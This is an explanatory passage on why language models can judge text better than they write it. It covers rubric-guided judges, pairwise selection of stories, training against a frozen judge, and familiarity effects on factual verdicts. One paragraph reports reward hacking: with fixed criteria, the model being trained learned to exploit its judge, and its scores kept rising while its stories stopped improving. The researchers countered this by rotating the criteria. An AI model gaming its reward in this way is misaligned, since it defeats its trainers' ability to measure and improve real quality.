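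In an automated search for better instructions, the best prompt partly solved the problem by having the judge list items and check them one at a time. This replaces the search for something absent with a series of checks for something present. For the inquiry summary, though, a judge would first have to list the report's important findings, which takes almost as much understanding as writing the summary.

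### Fiction

*Rubric Curriculum RL* also reports a gap in fiction, where a story has no source to be faithful to. Qwen3-4B wrote several short stories for the same prompt and compared them in pairs to choose the best one. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, tended to prefer the chosen story to one picked without comparison, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

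When a model chooses between two stories, the expected gain in quality depends on how much they differ and how well the model can tell which is better. In the simplest case,

gain = average difference in quality × (chance of picking the better story − ½).

If two stories differ by 20 points on average and the model picks the better one 70% of the time, the gain over choosing at random is 20 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 4 points. The gain is zero if the stories are equally good or the model chooses at random, and negative if it tends to pick the worse one. A lack of difference between answers may also explain the result on Natural Questions, because if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, even a perfect judge can't choose a better one.

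The researchers then used the gap for training. A frozen copy of the original model compared new stories in pairs, and training made the model more likely to produce the winners. The comparisons covered 13 criteria, such as plot and dialogue, and the researchers introduced a new one every 100 steps. With a fixed set of criteria and ordinary scores, the model had learned to exploit the judge. Its scores kept rising after the stories stopped improving, and some stories contained stray fragments that weren't English.

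Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the model had learned something readers value, and that the improvement was not just a quirk of AI judges. But picking the better of two stories is easier than scoring one. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59% of pairs, yet gave them slightly lower scores on a fixed scale, 40.0 against 40.8. A judge of this kind can identify the better of two summaries without being able to tell whether either is good enough.

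### Recognition, length and familiarity

Recognition may be easier than recall for models, as it often is for people. A model judging an answer chooses between two words, while a model producing one must pick the right token from many thousands, often several times in a row. This explanation fits the order in which models learned the invented facts. It doesn't explain why Qwen-2 gained nothing from judging its own answers to trivia questions, or why models keep accepting answers they no longer produce.

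The length of the output probably matters too. If a model chooses each word well enough 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only 37% of its 100-word summaries will have no bad choices. The two-word experiment fits this. But length can't be the whole explanation. Answers to questions about invented facts are also short, yet they did show a gap, and the advantage disappeared on the normal-length summaries that Swamy and colleagues scored with ROUGE-L.

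Familiarity explains more of the results on facts. A model may accept a statement because it resembles text from its training. Seeing "Hoibalbali cures Axzazari" a few times could make the statement familiar before the model can produce the name unaided. The old answer would stay familiar after an update, and so would last week's number-one song. A model's own mistakes would be especially hard for it to reject, because it produced them as likely answers.

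Nobody has yet shown that familiarity is the cause. Researchers could test this by training models on sentences stating that Hoibalbali no longer cures the disease. If verdicts depend mainly on familiarity, mentioning the old answer again could make models more likely to accept it. If the models learned to reject it, the problem would lie mostly in the training data, as Davidson and colleagues believe.

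Familiarity explains less about summaries and stories, because a new story isn't in the training data and a judge of faithfulness can compare a claim with the source instead of relying on memory. The idea that a good scorer is simpler than a good writer has more support for these tasks, though mostly when the scorer judges which text people prefer.

In 2023, Peter West and colleagues described an opposite gap, the "generative AI paradox", in which models seemed better at producing work than at understanding it. Davidson and colleagues see no contradiction, because West and colleagues studied a different kind of task. The gap may partly arise because a model writing about a railway accident can choose to keep to what it handles well, while somebody who questions it about the result can ask about any detail.
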